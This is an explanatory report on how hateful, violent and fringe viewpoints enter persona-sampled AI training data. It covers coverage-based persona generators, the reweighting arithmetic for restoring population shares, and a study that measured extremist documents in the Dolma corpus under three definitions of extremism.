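# Extremist and Repugnant Viewpoints in Persona-Sampled Training Data

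## How personas are used to make training data, and where extremist views enter

To make AI training data, developers use personas, which are short descriptions of invented people, such as a retired nurse in Manila or a young farmer who distrusts banks. They give each description to a language model and ask it to write as that person would. Using thousands of personas produces more varied text than prompting the same model without them, and it costs far less than recruiting people. Developers use the text to test models and in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant.

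Persona collections have become very large, and one of them, Persona Hub, holds a billion personas. Their builders often don't specify whom the personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 43 per cent aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", while only 35 per cent discussed whether their personas were representative. Any general population includes some people with hateful or violent views, so a developer who never specifies the population has not decided how to handle them.

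### From a target distribution to a trained model

The developer first chooses a target distribution, which sets the share of each kind of persona. One option is to copy a real population. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a sampler that draws realistic combinations of age, education, occupation and income from census data. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) deliberately departed from real proportions in *PersonaFactory*. They drew occupations independently of country because their early Swiss profiles were mostly watchmakers and software engineers. Neither list of attributes includes moral or political convictions, so hateful personas can enter such a collection only by accident, through details that a model adds. A developer who wants to cover values has to add them to the target distribution and decide how wide a range to include.

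To build the personas, Doan and colleagues had three models fill in a fixed form for each invented person, and a fourth model checked the results for coherence, realism and stereotyping. About 95 per cent passed, and the bank holds 743,010 profiles. *PIKA* (2025) reports that synthetic prompts become easier and less diverse without personas. However, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) points to earlier work in which finely detailed personas added little variety of wording beyond what a longer prompt gives.

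In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected hateful personas to train programs that detect hate speech. They took long, hostile posts from a politically extreme board on the forum 4chan and had a model infer what sort of person probably wrote each one. After removing near-duplicates, they had 257,473 hateful personas, to which they added 200,000 general ones. They then picked 2,285 personas that were as different from one another as possible, of which 1,285 (56 per cent) came from the hateful set.

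A model then answers as each persona, and some views are unintentionally lost at this step. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 155,380 prompts to eight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable answers to 99.2 per cent of them, and Claude-3-Haiku to 12.3 per cent. The choice of model can therefore determine how many extremist answers remain in the data, whatever the target distribution.

The generated texts are then filtered, which can lower or raise the share of extremist views. Doan and colleagues screened their conversations for six faults, such as a change of language or a failure to address the request, and cut the set from about 1.6 million conversations to 1.24 million. None of the six faults concerned the values expressed. Zhang and colleagues asked for favourable views in half of their prompts, and a panel of six automatic judges labelled 13.9 per cent of the resulting texts hateful. They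 then built a training set of 67,452 texts in which exactly half were hateful, more than triple the original share, because a detector learns best from balanced examples.

The last step is training. Doan and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on their conversations. On most capability tests, it matched a model trained on the original conversations. It also adapted its style more closely to the user.

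### Why developers want a spread of values

Post-training narrows what a model expresses. Some of this is intended, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, showed that the narrowing goes beyond changing the model's default. They trained three models on questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism, and rewarded only one side. With ordinary supervised training, the models soon chose the rewarded side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also lost the ability to argue from the other side, even when a prompt explicitly told them to.

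The mixture of opinions in the training data also affects the model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built eleven training sets in which one demographic group's opinions made up between 0 and 100 per cent of the examples. Under all five training recipes they tried, the models exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered in training. An opinion that makes up 30 per cent of the examples tends to appear in fewer than 30 per cent of the answers. Letting the model reason before it answered removed most of the exaggeration. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise finds that the same training method reduces diversity by different amounts depending on the training data.

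Some of the views that become less common after post-training are political. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), models become much more likely to bring up universal basic income and worker retraining, and much less likely to mention reforming landlordship or pensions.

Models that learn from their own output drift in a similar way. According to the earlier research summarised in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), the tails of the distribution, which contain rare views, disappear first, and quality declines afterwards. In the simple formal account in *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), each new model trains on a mixture of human text and the previous model's text, and it moves away from the human distribution unless the synthetic text imitates people perfectly. Persona data is also synthetic, so it can slow the drift only if the personas lead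 the model to write things it would not have written anyway.

There is also a moral argument. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) hold that fitting a model to the average preference treats human disagreement as noise, and that a system meant for everyone should be able to represent many values. These arguments support including reasonable views that post-training suppresses. They don't necessarily support including hateful ones, since Dierking and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which both answers were reasonable.

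### Density matching and support coverage

Personas can be sampled in the proportions found in a real population (density matching), or so that every part of the range of possible views is represented, however few people hold those views (support coverage). *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, argues for support coverage when the aim is to stress-test a system.

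In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, a survey asks how many civil rights newcomers should have, with five possible positions from "all" to "none". Two adults choose "none". If a developer samples ten personas in proportion to how common each position is, the sample will almost certainly leave that view out. If the developer spreads the ten evenly over the five positions, two personas will hold it. The view then rises from 0.2 per cent of the town to 20 per cent of the sample, even though the developer may have had no interest in extremists.

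The developer can change that outcome by ending the scale at "most rights", so that no extremist appears, or by drawing a second sample from the finished personas to restore the real proportions, as Paglieri and colleagues point out. Their purpose was simulation and testing, and their results do not show that a model should train on what such personas write.

### Hateful, violent, fringe and unpopular views

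A hateful view is hostile to people for what they are. Zhang and colleagues follow the United Nations in defining hate speech as offensive discourse that targets people for inherent characteristics such as race, religion or gender. A landlord who thinks everyone of a certain religion is dishonest and will not rent to them holds a mild form of hateful view.

A violent view approves of physical harm as a means to some end. It need not involve hatred of any group. For example, a villager might believe that residents may rough up surveyors to stop a new road. A fringe moral view is one that very few people hold. It can be gentle, such as the view that picking flowers is wrong because plants have interests of their own. A merely unpopular view has many supporters but more opponents, such as the view that voting should be compulsory, in a country where a third of the public agrees.

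It is a mistake to arrange these along a single line from normal to extreme. The landlord's prejudice may be common where he lives, and the flower-lover may be the only one in the district. A rule that removes rare views would delete her and keep him. Sorensen and colleagues see the same difficulty in any model that mirrors a population, because it will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. A rule that removes unacceptable views has to rely on somebody's idea of the acceptable, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that deciding which perspectives are "in bounds" may silence marginalised people whose opinions fall outside the mainstream. (How to define extremism precisely, and how to count it, is a problem of its own.)

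### Four roles for a repugnant persona

Much of the disagreement about such personas comes from people having different uses in mind. The important difference between these uses is what the trained model learns from the persona, and there are four possibilities.

The persona can be a voice that the model learns to speak in. The developer trains the model on the persona's own words, which makes them more probable as output. *Polypersona* (Dash, Karri and colleagues, 2025) tuned small chat models this way to answer surveys in character. If the persona is an extremist, the model learns to produce hateful text. A novelist or a historian may want such a model, but the training may also affect the assistant persona, the default character in which the model answers when nobody has asked for another.

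The persona can be a rater. A model produces several answers, the persona says which it prefers, and training rewards the preferred kind. Ziems and colleagues describe a dataset called PERSONA that simulates 1,500 users and supplies prompts with their feedback. A model trained on a bigoted persona's ratings may never see a hateful sentence from it, but can still learn its preferences. The effect depends heavily on whether the developer pools the ratings. In a pooled reward, a bigot's preferences influence the answers that everybody receives. If each rating is labeled with the rater's identity, the model can learn what that rater likes without adopting it as a default. Removing the rater altogether also loses a little useful data, such as the rater's ordinary preferences about recipes and tax advice.

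The persona can be a simulated user to whom the model replies. In PersonaFactory, for example, the profile shapes the user's messages, and the assistant's replies become the examples to imitate. Real assistants do encounter users with hateful views, and one trained only on conversations with pleasant users may handle them badly. Doan and colleagues let the answering model see the user's profile so that it could match the user's style. A developer who used this method with extremist personas would need to make sure that the replies matched the user's tone without adopting the user's opinions. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated user has two roles, asking the questions and giving feedback on the answers.

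Finally, the persona can supply a viewpoint that the model learns to describe, predict or recognise in a text, without speaking as the persona. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues are an example. Other models wrote the hateful passages in the personas' voices, and the detectors learned only to label them.

Training a model to describe a view can affect its ability to voice it. Dierking and colleagues took models that had lost the ability to argue the unrewarded side and trained them only to identify which of two answers expressed a given value. The models' ability to take that side on request rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while they mostly kept their defaults. The two tasks had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery, and the values were harmless. Still, a developer who teaches a model to recognise an extremist's reasoning may also be teaching it something about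 producing that reasoning.

The case for including extremist views therefore differs by role. A good reason to simulate an extremist user does not by itself justify rewarding an extremist's preferences, and evidence that training on text written in a hateful voice does harm does not show that training on descriptions of hateful views does too. The following sections specify which role each piece of evidence concerns.

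### The dispute

Those who want repugnant personas in the data point out that such people exist and that AI systems will have to deal with them. A moderation tool has to identify coded contempt. A student who asks why people joined a violent movement needs an account that its members would have recognised. Paglieri and colleagues argue that critical failures often come from rare users with extreme behaviour, whom a sample of typical people leaves out. Zhang and colleagues found that training on their data raised one detector's average score from 70.7 to 78.4 per cent, on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. Exclusion also requires someone to decide which views are morally acceptable, and people have a poor record of making that decision. A slaveholding society would have excluded the demand for abolition. On this view, a developer who deletes the repugnant personas only gives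 the model a falsely agreeable picture of humanity, through a decision that few people can see or contest.

Opponents reply that training data shapes a system's behaviour, so a developer cannot treat it as a neutral record of who exists. Sampling for coverage can give a tiny group's contempt a larger share of the data than the group has of the population, and the people whom that group despises will use the assistant too. Mistakes can also spread between models. Liu and colleagues found that a model's value preferences passed to smaller models that learned from its output, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. The personas may also fail to provide the promised insight because, as Ziems and colleagues note, simulated personas tend to collapse into caricature, and a caricature of an extremist conveys the hatred without explaining it. Even Sorensen and colleagues,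 who argue for models that can take up many perspectives, accept that developers may want to exclude hate speech from them. Opponents add that if a model does need to know what extremists think, it can learn that from descriptions, without being trained to speak in their voice or earn their approval.

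## Google DeepMind's Persona Generators: what a coverage objective does to rare views

Paglieri and colleagues set out to deliberately produce personas with extreme opinions. They wanted a single program, a Persona Generator, to create a varied population for any setting, from organic farmers in Kenya in 2023 to German civilians in 1943. Asking a model for "diverse personas" had produced groups of similar people, so they defined a diversity score and used an automated search to rewrite the program to raise it. The score doesn't specifically measure hatred or violence, so whether hateful or violent views appear, and how often, depends on the questionnaires and on how the scoring works.

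### From a short description to a cloud of points

A developer begins with a phrase, such as job losses from highly capable AI in 2035. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, expands the phrase into a paragraph of context and generates two or three axes of diversity, or ways people might differ. For the job-loss scenario, the axes were how threatening people find the technology and how much opportunity they see in it. Gemini then writes statements for each axis, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Paglieri and colleagues made 50 questionnaires this way, using 40 during the search and keeping 10 for a final test.

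The axes largely determine whether extremists appear. One questionnaire covers American conspiracy theories, and a population that spans its three axes has to include people who believe nearly all of them. Covering the range of British attitudes to empire in 1900, the subject of another questionnaire, also requires extreme views, but a questionnaire about sleep quality doesn't. Gemini also determines how far each axis extends, though nobody asks it to, because the end of an axis is full agreement with the strongest statements Gemini wrote.

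The generator then works in two stages. The first gives every persona a position on each axis and a brief matching description. In the second, a smaller Google model, Gemma 3, expands each description into a full persona. Elias, a persona in the job-loss scenario, had positions of 0.91 out of 1 for threat and 0.23 for opportunity. Gemma made him a former union electrician who assumes that any new use of AI will take something from people like him.

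The best generators choose the positions by quasi-random sampling, which spaces points more evenly than chance would. With 25 personas, about five land in the top fifth of any given axis, and about one lands in the top fifth of any two axes at once.

Next, Gemma answers the questionnaire as each persona, using a simulation library called Concordia. It bases each response on what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is and what such a person would do. The researchers erase the persona's memory after each statement so that one answer can't influence the next. They turn the answers into numbers and average them along each axis. A persona with averages of 4.6 and 1.8 becomes the point (4.6, 1.8), and the population becomes a cloud of points.

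Scoring the answers instead of the descriptions is a sensible precaution against persona collapse, in which a model answers almost identically for personas that should differ. If the generator describes a fanatic but Gemma gives mild answers in that role, the persona counts as mild. But the same model writes and plays the personas, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a different model would play them as distinctly.

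### Six measures of spread

Paglieri and colleagues score each cloud in six ways.

| Metric | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of 10,000 random points in the space that lie within a set radius of at least one persona | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | The size of the smallest convex shape that contains every persona; with two axes, the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points | Higher |
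| Minimum pairwise distance | The distance between the two most similar personas | Higher |
| Mean pairwise distance | The average distance over all pairs of personas | Higher |
| Dispersion | The radius of the largest empty region, estimated as the greatest distance from any of 10,000 random points to its nearest persona | Lower |
| KL divergence | A measure of how far the population's distribution departs from an evenly spread reference | Lower |

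If the coverage radius were large enough, a single persona would cover the whole space. The researchers therefore use the smallest radius at which an evenly spaced population of the same size as the one being scored covers at least 99 per cent of the space, averaged over 1,000 trials. This radius shrinks as the population grows, so an ideal population scores about 0.99 whatever its size.

Suppose that 24 of 25 personas are moderates near the middle of the space. Making the 25th a moderate too adds almost nothing to coverage, because the others already cover the same points. Placing it in an empty corner instead raises coverage, stretches the hull and increases the mean distance. The search can improve its score by making such replacements until the corners are full. The score does not depend on whether the personas in a corner are saintly or want their neighbours driven out.

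Combining the metrics does prevent some absurd populations. A generator could maximise hull volume alone with a few extreme personas, and it could raise the mean distance by placing personas in opposite corners. Both would leave the middle empty, which would worsen coverage and dispersion.

### Five hundred rounds of rewriting

The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and the system keeps the versions that score well. Paglieri and colleagues started it with three generators. One gave each persona formative memories from childhood onwards, one created personas in small batches, and one used quasi-random positions. Ten separate lines of programs then evolved from these over 500 iterations. Testing a candidate generator on all 40 questionnaires, with 25 personas for each, required 1,000 personas and 10,000 answers.

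AlphaEvolve kept the best program for each metric in each line, up to 60 in total. About every 100 iterations, it replaced the weakest lines with copies from the strongest. After the first replacement, only descendants of the quasi-random generator remained in stage one. The childhood memories soon disappeared from stage two as well. The winning programs described how a persona reasons and acts in the present, sometimes as a first-person paragraph and sometimes as a list of rules.

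Some of the instructions used in the search also encouraged extremes. For each mutation, Gemini received an instruction drawn at random from a list. One told it to request personas at "the extreme ends of the diversity axes", and others called for unusual combinations of traits or for sample characters from the ends of each axis. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the evolved programs repeat these instructions closely. The extremity of the final populations may therefore come partly from the instructions as well as from the metrics, and developers who reuse the code will inherit the influence of both.

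### What the evolved generators achieved

On the 10 test questionnaires, the best generator reached a coverage of 0.82, a fairly modest lead over the 0.73 for Nemotron Personas. Nemotron Personas is a fixed collection that follows US demographic statistics, and nobody designed it for these questionnaires.

The differences were larger when Paglieri and colleagues generated 100 personas per questionnaire. Coverage was 0.59 for the evolved generator, 0.52 for a generator that simply prompted the model for diversity, and 0.31 for Nemotron. The long search behind the evolved generator raised coverage by only 0.07 over the diversity prompt. It raised hull volume much more, from 0.36 to 0.68, so most of what it added was at the outer edge.

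The evolved population may even be concentrated at the edges rather than in the middle. Its personas were 3.07 units apart on average. If the axes use the questionnaires' 1-to-5 scale, two random points would average about 2.1 units apart on two axes and 2.65 on three. A larger average means that personas cluster towards the ends of the axes. The evolved population was also further from an even spread than the one from simple prompting, with a KL divergence of 26.8 against 20.7. An extremist corner could therefore receive more than an equal share of the personas, although these figures don't show which corners were crowded.

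The search used populations of only 25, so a single persona makes up 4 per cent of the total. The researchers report no error bars because repeating the whole search was too expensive, and the lead might differ in another run. They also found that the test questionnaires happened to be slightly easier to cover than the others.

Extreme answers to a questionnaire don't always lead to extreme behaviour. In one test, pairs of personas argued after a car crash. Personas from the older generators stayed polite even when a careless driver had badly damaged their car, while some from the evolved generators quarrelled until one threatened to call the police. In another test, each persona told a joke. The evolved generators produced more variety in both tests, but the measurements were noisy and, unlike the questionnaire scores, didn't rise steadily during the search.

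Paglieri and colleagues compared their personas with human data on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. The personas reached 62.9 per cent coverage, and 98 per cent of them fell within human bounds. This is good evidence that the generator seldom invents impossible personalities, though it misses more than a third of the space. It is much weaker evidence about moral views, because a very anxious or disagreeable person need not be an extremist, and a model that can imitate shyness may not accurately portray how someone comes to approve of a massacre. A developer would need answers from people who hold extreme moral views to know whether personas at the far end of a moral axis resemble anyone.

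### Measuring coverage against real people

The six metrics treat every point in the space as equally worth reaching. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, instead measure coverage against human responses. They collect answers to an open-ended task, such as finding new uses for a rope or writing Harry Potter fan fiction, and represent each answer as a point so that similar answers are close together. Coverage is the share of human answers that have a model's answer nearby. A second measure is the share of the model's answers that are near at least one human answer.

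By this standard, five ordinary models covered 47 per cent of the human fan fiction on average, while a second human sample of the same size covered 89 per cent. The shortfall was greatest for unusual writing. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, improved coverage on every task but also produced more answers unlike anything a person had written. Pooling several models also helped, but each added model improved coverage by less.

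For moral views, a human reference sample would keep the generator from inventing positions that nobody holds. It would not keep out extremists, since some real people are extremists. The generator would also inherit the sample's gaps, which would probably include any group as rare as ten people in a million. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, an earlier abstract on the same framework, starts from a sample of "legitimate human responses". Hardly anyone would dispute what is legitimate in fan fiction, but whoever assembles the reference sample for a survey on political violence would have to decide which views count as legitimate before measuring anything.

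### How much upweighting a coverage target causes

Density matching and full coverage are the ends of a continuous range, and a developer can choose a point between them. Let p be the share of the population that holds a view. The developer raises each share to a power α and divides by the total, so that the new shares add up to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

The sample matches the population when α is 1 and gives every view an equal share when α is 0. Values in between increase the share of rare views but keep it below that of common ones.

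Suppose a survey sorts a population into five bands by support for political violence. The bands and their shares are invented for the example.

| Support for political violence | α = 1 (population) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30.8% | 20% |
| Slight | 30% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Moderate | 20% | 21.8% | 20% |
| Strong | 8% | 13.8% | 20% |
| Very strong | 2% | 6.9% | 20% |

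Full coverage makes the strongest supporters ten times as common as they are in the population, and setting α to 0.5 makes them about three and a half times as common. A set of 1,000 personas contains 20 of them at the population rate, 69 when α is 0.5, and 200 under full coverage.

The result also depends on where the survey's designer draws the boundaries. If the designer splits the top band in two, with 1 per cent of people in each half, equal shares give the two halves a third of the sample between them, even though nobody's opinion has changed. With density matching, the split makes no difference, because the halves still add up to 2 per cent. A Persona Generator uses continuous axes instead of bands, but it has a similar weakness. If Gemini writes statements that stretch one end of an axis over fine gradations of violence, violent views will take up more of the space, and more of the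 personas will hold them.

### Recovering the real proportions

Paglieri and colleagues claim that resampling can restore any real distribution, and in this example it can. The developer weights each persona by its band's share of the population divided by the band's share of the sample. Since the bands have equal shares of the sample, the weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, from no support to very strong support. A weighted average over the personas then reflects the population.

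The weights cost some precision, because the result now relies heavily on the personas with large weights. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted personas that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 200 personas in each band, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,484. The effective sample size for estimating an average over the whole population is therefore a million divided by 1,484, or about 674, but the developer has 200 strong supporters of violence to study instead of 20. Setting α to 0.5 seems better than equal shares for many purposes, because it raises the effective size to about 916 and still leaves 69 personas in the top band.

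Building a dataset with the right proportions, and not just a weighted average, requires discarding personas. The band with no support has only 200 personas but must make up 40 per cent of the dataset, so the largest possible set without duplicates has 500 personas, 10 of them from the top band.

The claim is mathematically correct if the population covers everything and the developer knows the target distribution, but neither condition is easy to ensure. A coverage of 0.82 leaves 18 per cent of the space with no persona nearby, and reweighting can't add the missing personas. Paglieri and colleagues also recommend their method for cases where the real distribution is unknown, such as reactions to a technology that doesn't exist yet, and there the developer has no target to resample to.

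Resampling also corrects little beyond what the developer measures. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, tested this on a different collection. They wrote more than 160,000 personas from people's posts on blogs, Twitter and Reddit, and had models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each one. They then selected 5,000 personas whose answers collectively resembled those of a million real people. The average mismatch on the Big Five fell by 29 per cent, from 0.264 to 0.186. On three other psychological questionnaires, which they hadn't used for the selection, it fell by only about 5 per cent, from 0.239 to 0.226. A developer who restores the true level of support for violence shouldn't expect the personas' views on religion or women to become accurate too.

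Before writing any personas, Hu and colleagues also removed posts that a model had labelled harmful. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves hateful views out of the collection, and resampling can't put them back.

Some developers might keep all the personas and apply the weights during training, so that the model learns less from each over-represented example, but there is reason to doubt that this would work. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that such weights affect a neural network early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can fit the examples perfectly. Some standard techniques for preventing overfitting restored part of the effect, but the right setting was not obvious. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*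 (2025), reached the same conclusion with image classifiers. Language models trained for a short time on persona data may behave differently. Still, removing the surplus examples before training is safer than giving them small weights.

### If nobody resamples before training

Developers can easily skip the extra step of resampling, because the generator's output already looks like a finished dataset. A persona's description doesn't indicate whether it represents far fewer people than another persona does. Someone who downloads the personas a year later may not know that the proportions of views were never meant to be realistic.

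If each of the 1,000 personas in the example writes ten texts, the strongest supporters of violence write 2,000 of the 10,000 texts, ten times as many as the 200 they would write in a representative sample. A model trained on all of the texts won't necessarily express such support in a fifth of its answers, since Liu and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate whatever view is in the majority.

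The effect can be worse when the personas act as raters. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question about a riot, one of which makes excuses for the rioters. Everyone with at least moderate support for political violence prefers the excuses, and everyone else prefers the other answer. Only 30 per cent of the population prefers the excuses, but 60 per cent of the covering personas do. Training on the pooled ratings would reward an answer that most people reject, even though every persona chose as the real person would have. The strongest supporters of violence don't cause this alone, because equal shares also increase the weight of the band next to them.

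The same population does less damage if the personas are only users the model replies to. The additional extremists then give the model more practice with difficult conversations, but they displace some ordinary requests.

### A testing tool in a training pipeline

The case for coverage is convincing for stress-testing, the use Paglieri and colleagues had in mind. Their example is a mental health chatbot, which has to cope with rare users who have severe symptoms and trust nobody. One such persona can expose a dangerous answer that the developers can then fix, while an unrealistic persona wastes a little computing time. Heavily overrepresenting rare users doesn't matter as long as nobody mistakes the failure rate in the test for the rate in actual use.

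In training, the proportions of personas matter in themselves, and an unrealistic persona does more harm than in testing because the model can learn the caricature. A developer who uses the method for training therefore has to make decisions that a tester can leave open, such as how far each axis should extend, what share of personas should be at the far end, and whether the model will imitate the personas or only respond to them.

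The paper offers little guidance on those decisions. Its impact statement warns that malicious users could generate personas to run bots or disinformation campaigns, and advises researchers to use synthetic personas to supplement rather than replace human participants. It contains no rule for personas with hateful views. The researchers marked safeguards as not applicable in an attached checklist because they were not releasing datasets or models, although they plan to publish the code of their best generators. The omission is understandable for a testing tool, since a good stress test needs to include hostile users.

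A closely related method has improved a trained model. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) cites Persona Generators and uses a similar evolutionary search to create simulated customers for shops and airlines. The researchers trained a customer-service model on its successful conversations with a mixture of these customers and ordinary simulated ones. They compared it with a model trained only on the ordinary ones, in 239 live chats with 36 people. The model trained on the mixture completed the task in 36.4 per cent of its chats, compared with 29.5 per cent for the other model. Unwanted actions occurred in 10.2 per cent of its chats, compared with 18.6 per cent.

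Two features of that design make it a poor precedent for including extremists. First, the simulated customers differ in manner, such as how terse, forgetful or suspicious they are, while the task stays the same. Doan and colleagues likewise keep the user's request fixed when they rewrite a conversation in a persona's style. Second, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* measures coverage against real conversations, so a persona unlike any human customer lowers the score. The results support training a model on replies to a wide range of difficult customers, but they don't show what the model would learn if those customers also differed in which groups they hated.

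## Defining and counting extremist views: the Dolma corpus and a poll on Holocaust denial

A developer who wants to upweight a rare view, or later restore it to its real share, needs to know how many people hold it. That requires defining the view and counting the people who fit the definition, and small errors in either can matter a great deal when the view is rare. The evidence here on definitions comes from web text, and the evidence on counting comes from opinion polls. Neither concerns personas directly, but a developer who filters personas with a classifier, or builds them from survey answers, will run into the same errors.

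### Three definitions

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist writing in Dolma and compared three definitions of extremism. Dolma is an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text, used to train the OLMo language models.

One definition came from the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*. It covers promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance, if the aim is to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either. The government published it on 14 March 2024, although Nikolaev and Mattheis date it to 2014. It is still current, since the government repeats it in its March 2026 action plan, *Protecting What Matters*, and promises to embed it across government.

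The second definition, from J. M. Berger's book *Extremism* (2018), is the belief that one's own group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action can be anything from insults to genocide. The third, from Alex Schmid's handbook of terrorism research (2013), describes political expression, usually on the far left or far right, that the moderate mainstream finds unacceptable. Schmid adds a long list of typical traits, such as fanaticism, hostility to democracy and a preference for violence over persuasion.

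The same persona can be an extremist under one of these definitions but not under another. For example, a baker might believe that his people will survive only if a minority is driven out of the country, but never tell anyone. He is an extremist under Berger's definition. He isn't one under the official UK definition, because the government states that simply holding a belief, whatever it is, doesn't count. Schmid's definition is about expression, so it doesn't cover him either. An academic witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that people usually think of extremism as a belief system, which is closer to Berger's definition.

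If a model then writes an essay in the baker's voice, the essay may well promote the ideology. A developer who adopts the UK definition should therefore apply it to the texts personas write, not to the descriptions of the personas. A classifier that reads one text can't follow the government's guidance to officials, which is to look first for the person's intention and then for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months.

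Definitions of extremism also change. Withers' *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024) quotes the UK's earlier wording, which covered "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values", including democracy. A persona who argues peacefully for rule by a wise monarch could have counted as extremist under that wording, but probably doesn't under the new one, which requires an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. A dataset filtered in 2023 and another filtered in 2025 could differ for this reason alone.

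### Searching 200,000 documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma. They used four language models to check, yes or no, whether each document met each of the three definitions separately, and whether it met any of them when all three were combined in one prompt. They then rechecked every flagged document with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the combined prompt. The table shows how many documents each model flagged, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

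| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

With a single definition, the models flagged between 195 and 1,356 documents. Some of this variation came from inconsistent models. Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, which is illogical, and Nikolaev and Mattheis judged the model unreliable. Gemma was the most cautious, but it was also inconsistent. Of the 301 documents it flagged under Berger's definition alone, it rejected 69 when the same definition appeared beside the other two.

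After the recheck, the range narrowed to between 150 and 286. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the UK and Schmid definitions are almost equivalent in practice, despite their very different wording. The recheck may have made the results more alike, because GPT-4o mini applied the same prompt to every document, whichever definition had been used to select it. But Gemma's two sets already shared 154 documents before the recheck.

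### What the flagged documents contained

Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then closely read 30 documents, ten for each definition. Gemma had flagged all of them and GPT-4o mini had confirmed them.

| Expert's judgement | UK government | Berger | Schmid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
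| Highly partisan or violent, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Presents extreme ideas as normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two models had labeled all of these documents extremist, but only a third were extremist on a close reading. Mattheis used what amounts to a fourth definition, so the rest are not all clear mistakes by the models. Mattheis counted a text as extremist if it contained a known extremist narrative, promoted extremist figures or repeated an extremist conspiracy theory. The four hateful texts under Berger's definition may fit that definition well, since it counts verbal attacks as hostile action. The news reports are clearer mistakes. With one reader and ten texts per definition, the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance.

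Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, two of them explicitly calling for violence, and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, and the only related text was a news story about a jihadist attack. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly because official lists of banned organisations focus on it, or that Dolma's source sites contained little of it. The absence could also be due to chance. If one in five extremist texts in Dolma were jihadist, a sample of ten would include none about 11 per cent of the time.

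Slightly more than half of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate from this that the sample contains about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. Dolma has roughly five billion documents other than computer code, so that rate implies about 2.5 million. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Dolma would still contain hundreds of thousands. They regard the estimate as a lower bound because they could not practically recheck the documents that the models rejected.

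### An automatic filter for personas

A filter can classify almost every document correctly even when half of the documents it removes are harmless. If 100 of the 200 or so confirmed documents were false alarms, the two models together wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of the nearly 200,000 harmless documents in the sample. There would still be about as many false alarms as correct detections, because the sample contained so few extremist documents.

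Extremists are much more common in a persona collection built for coverage, so a larger share of the detections should be correct. But the error rate would probably rise above 0.05 per cent. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics and are easy to dismiss, while a collection that covers political opinion evenly contains many people with strong but acceptable views. Suppose 200 of 1,000 personas are extremists. At the Dolma error rate, the filter would wrongly remove less than one of the other 800. If it mistook one in ten of them for extremists, it would remove 80.

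The 30 documents give some idea of who those 80 might be. They could include a journalist who covers terrorist attacks, or a campaigner against extremism, since the one harmless text argued against extremism and polarisation. They could also include people whose politics the filter's builders don't know. All four unclear texts were about local politics outside Europe and the English-speaking world, and Mattheis could not classify them without more context. A filter that removes everything doubtful could therefore make the collection noticeably more Western, which would defeat much of the purpose of sampling for coverage.

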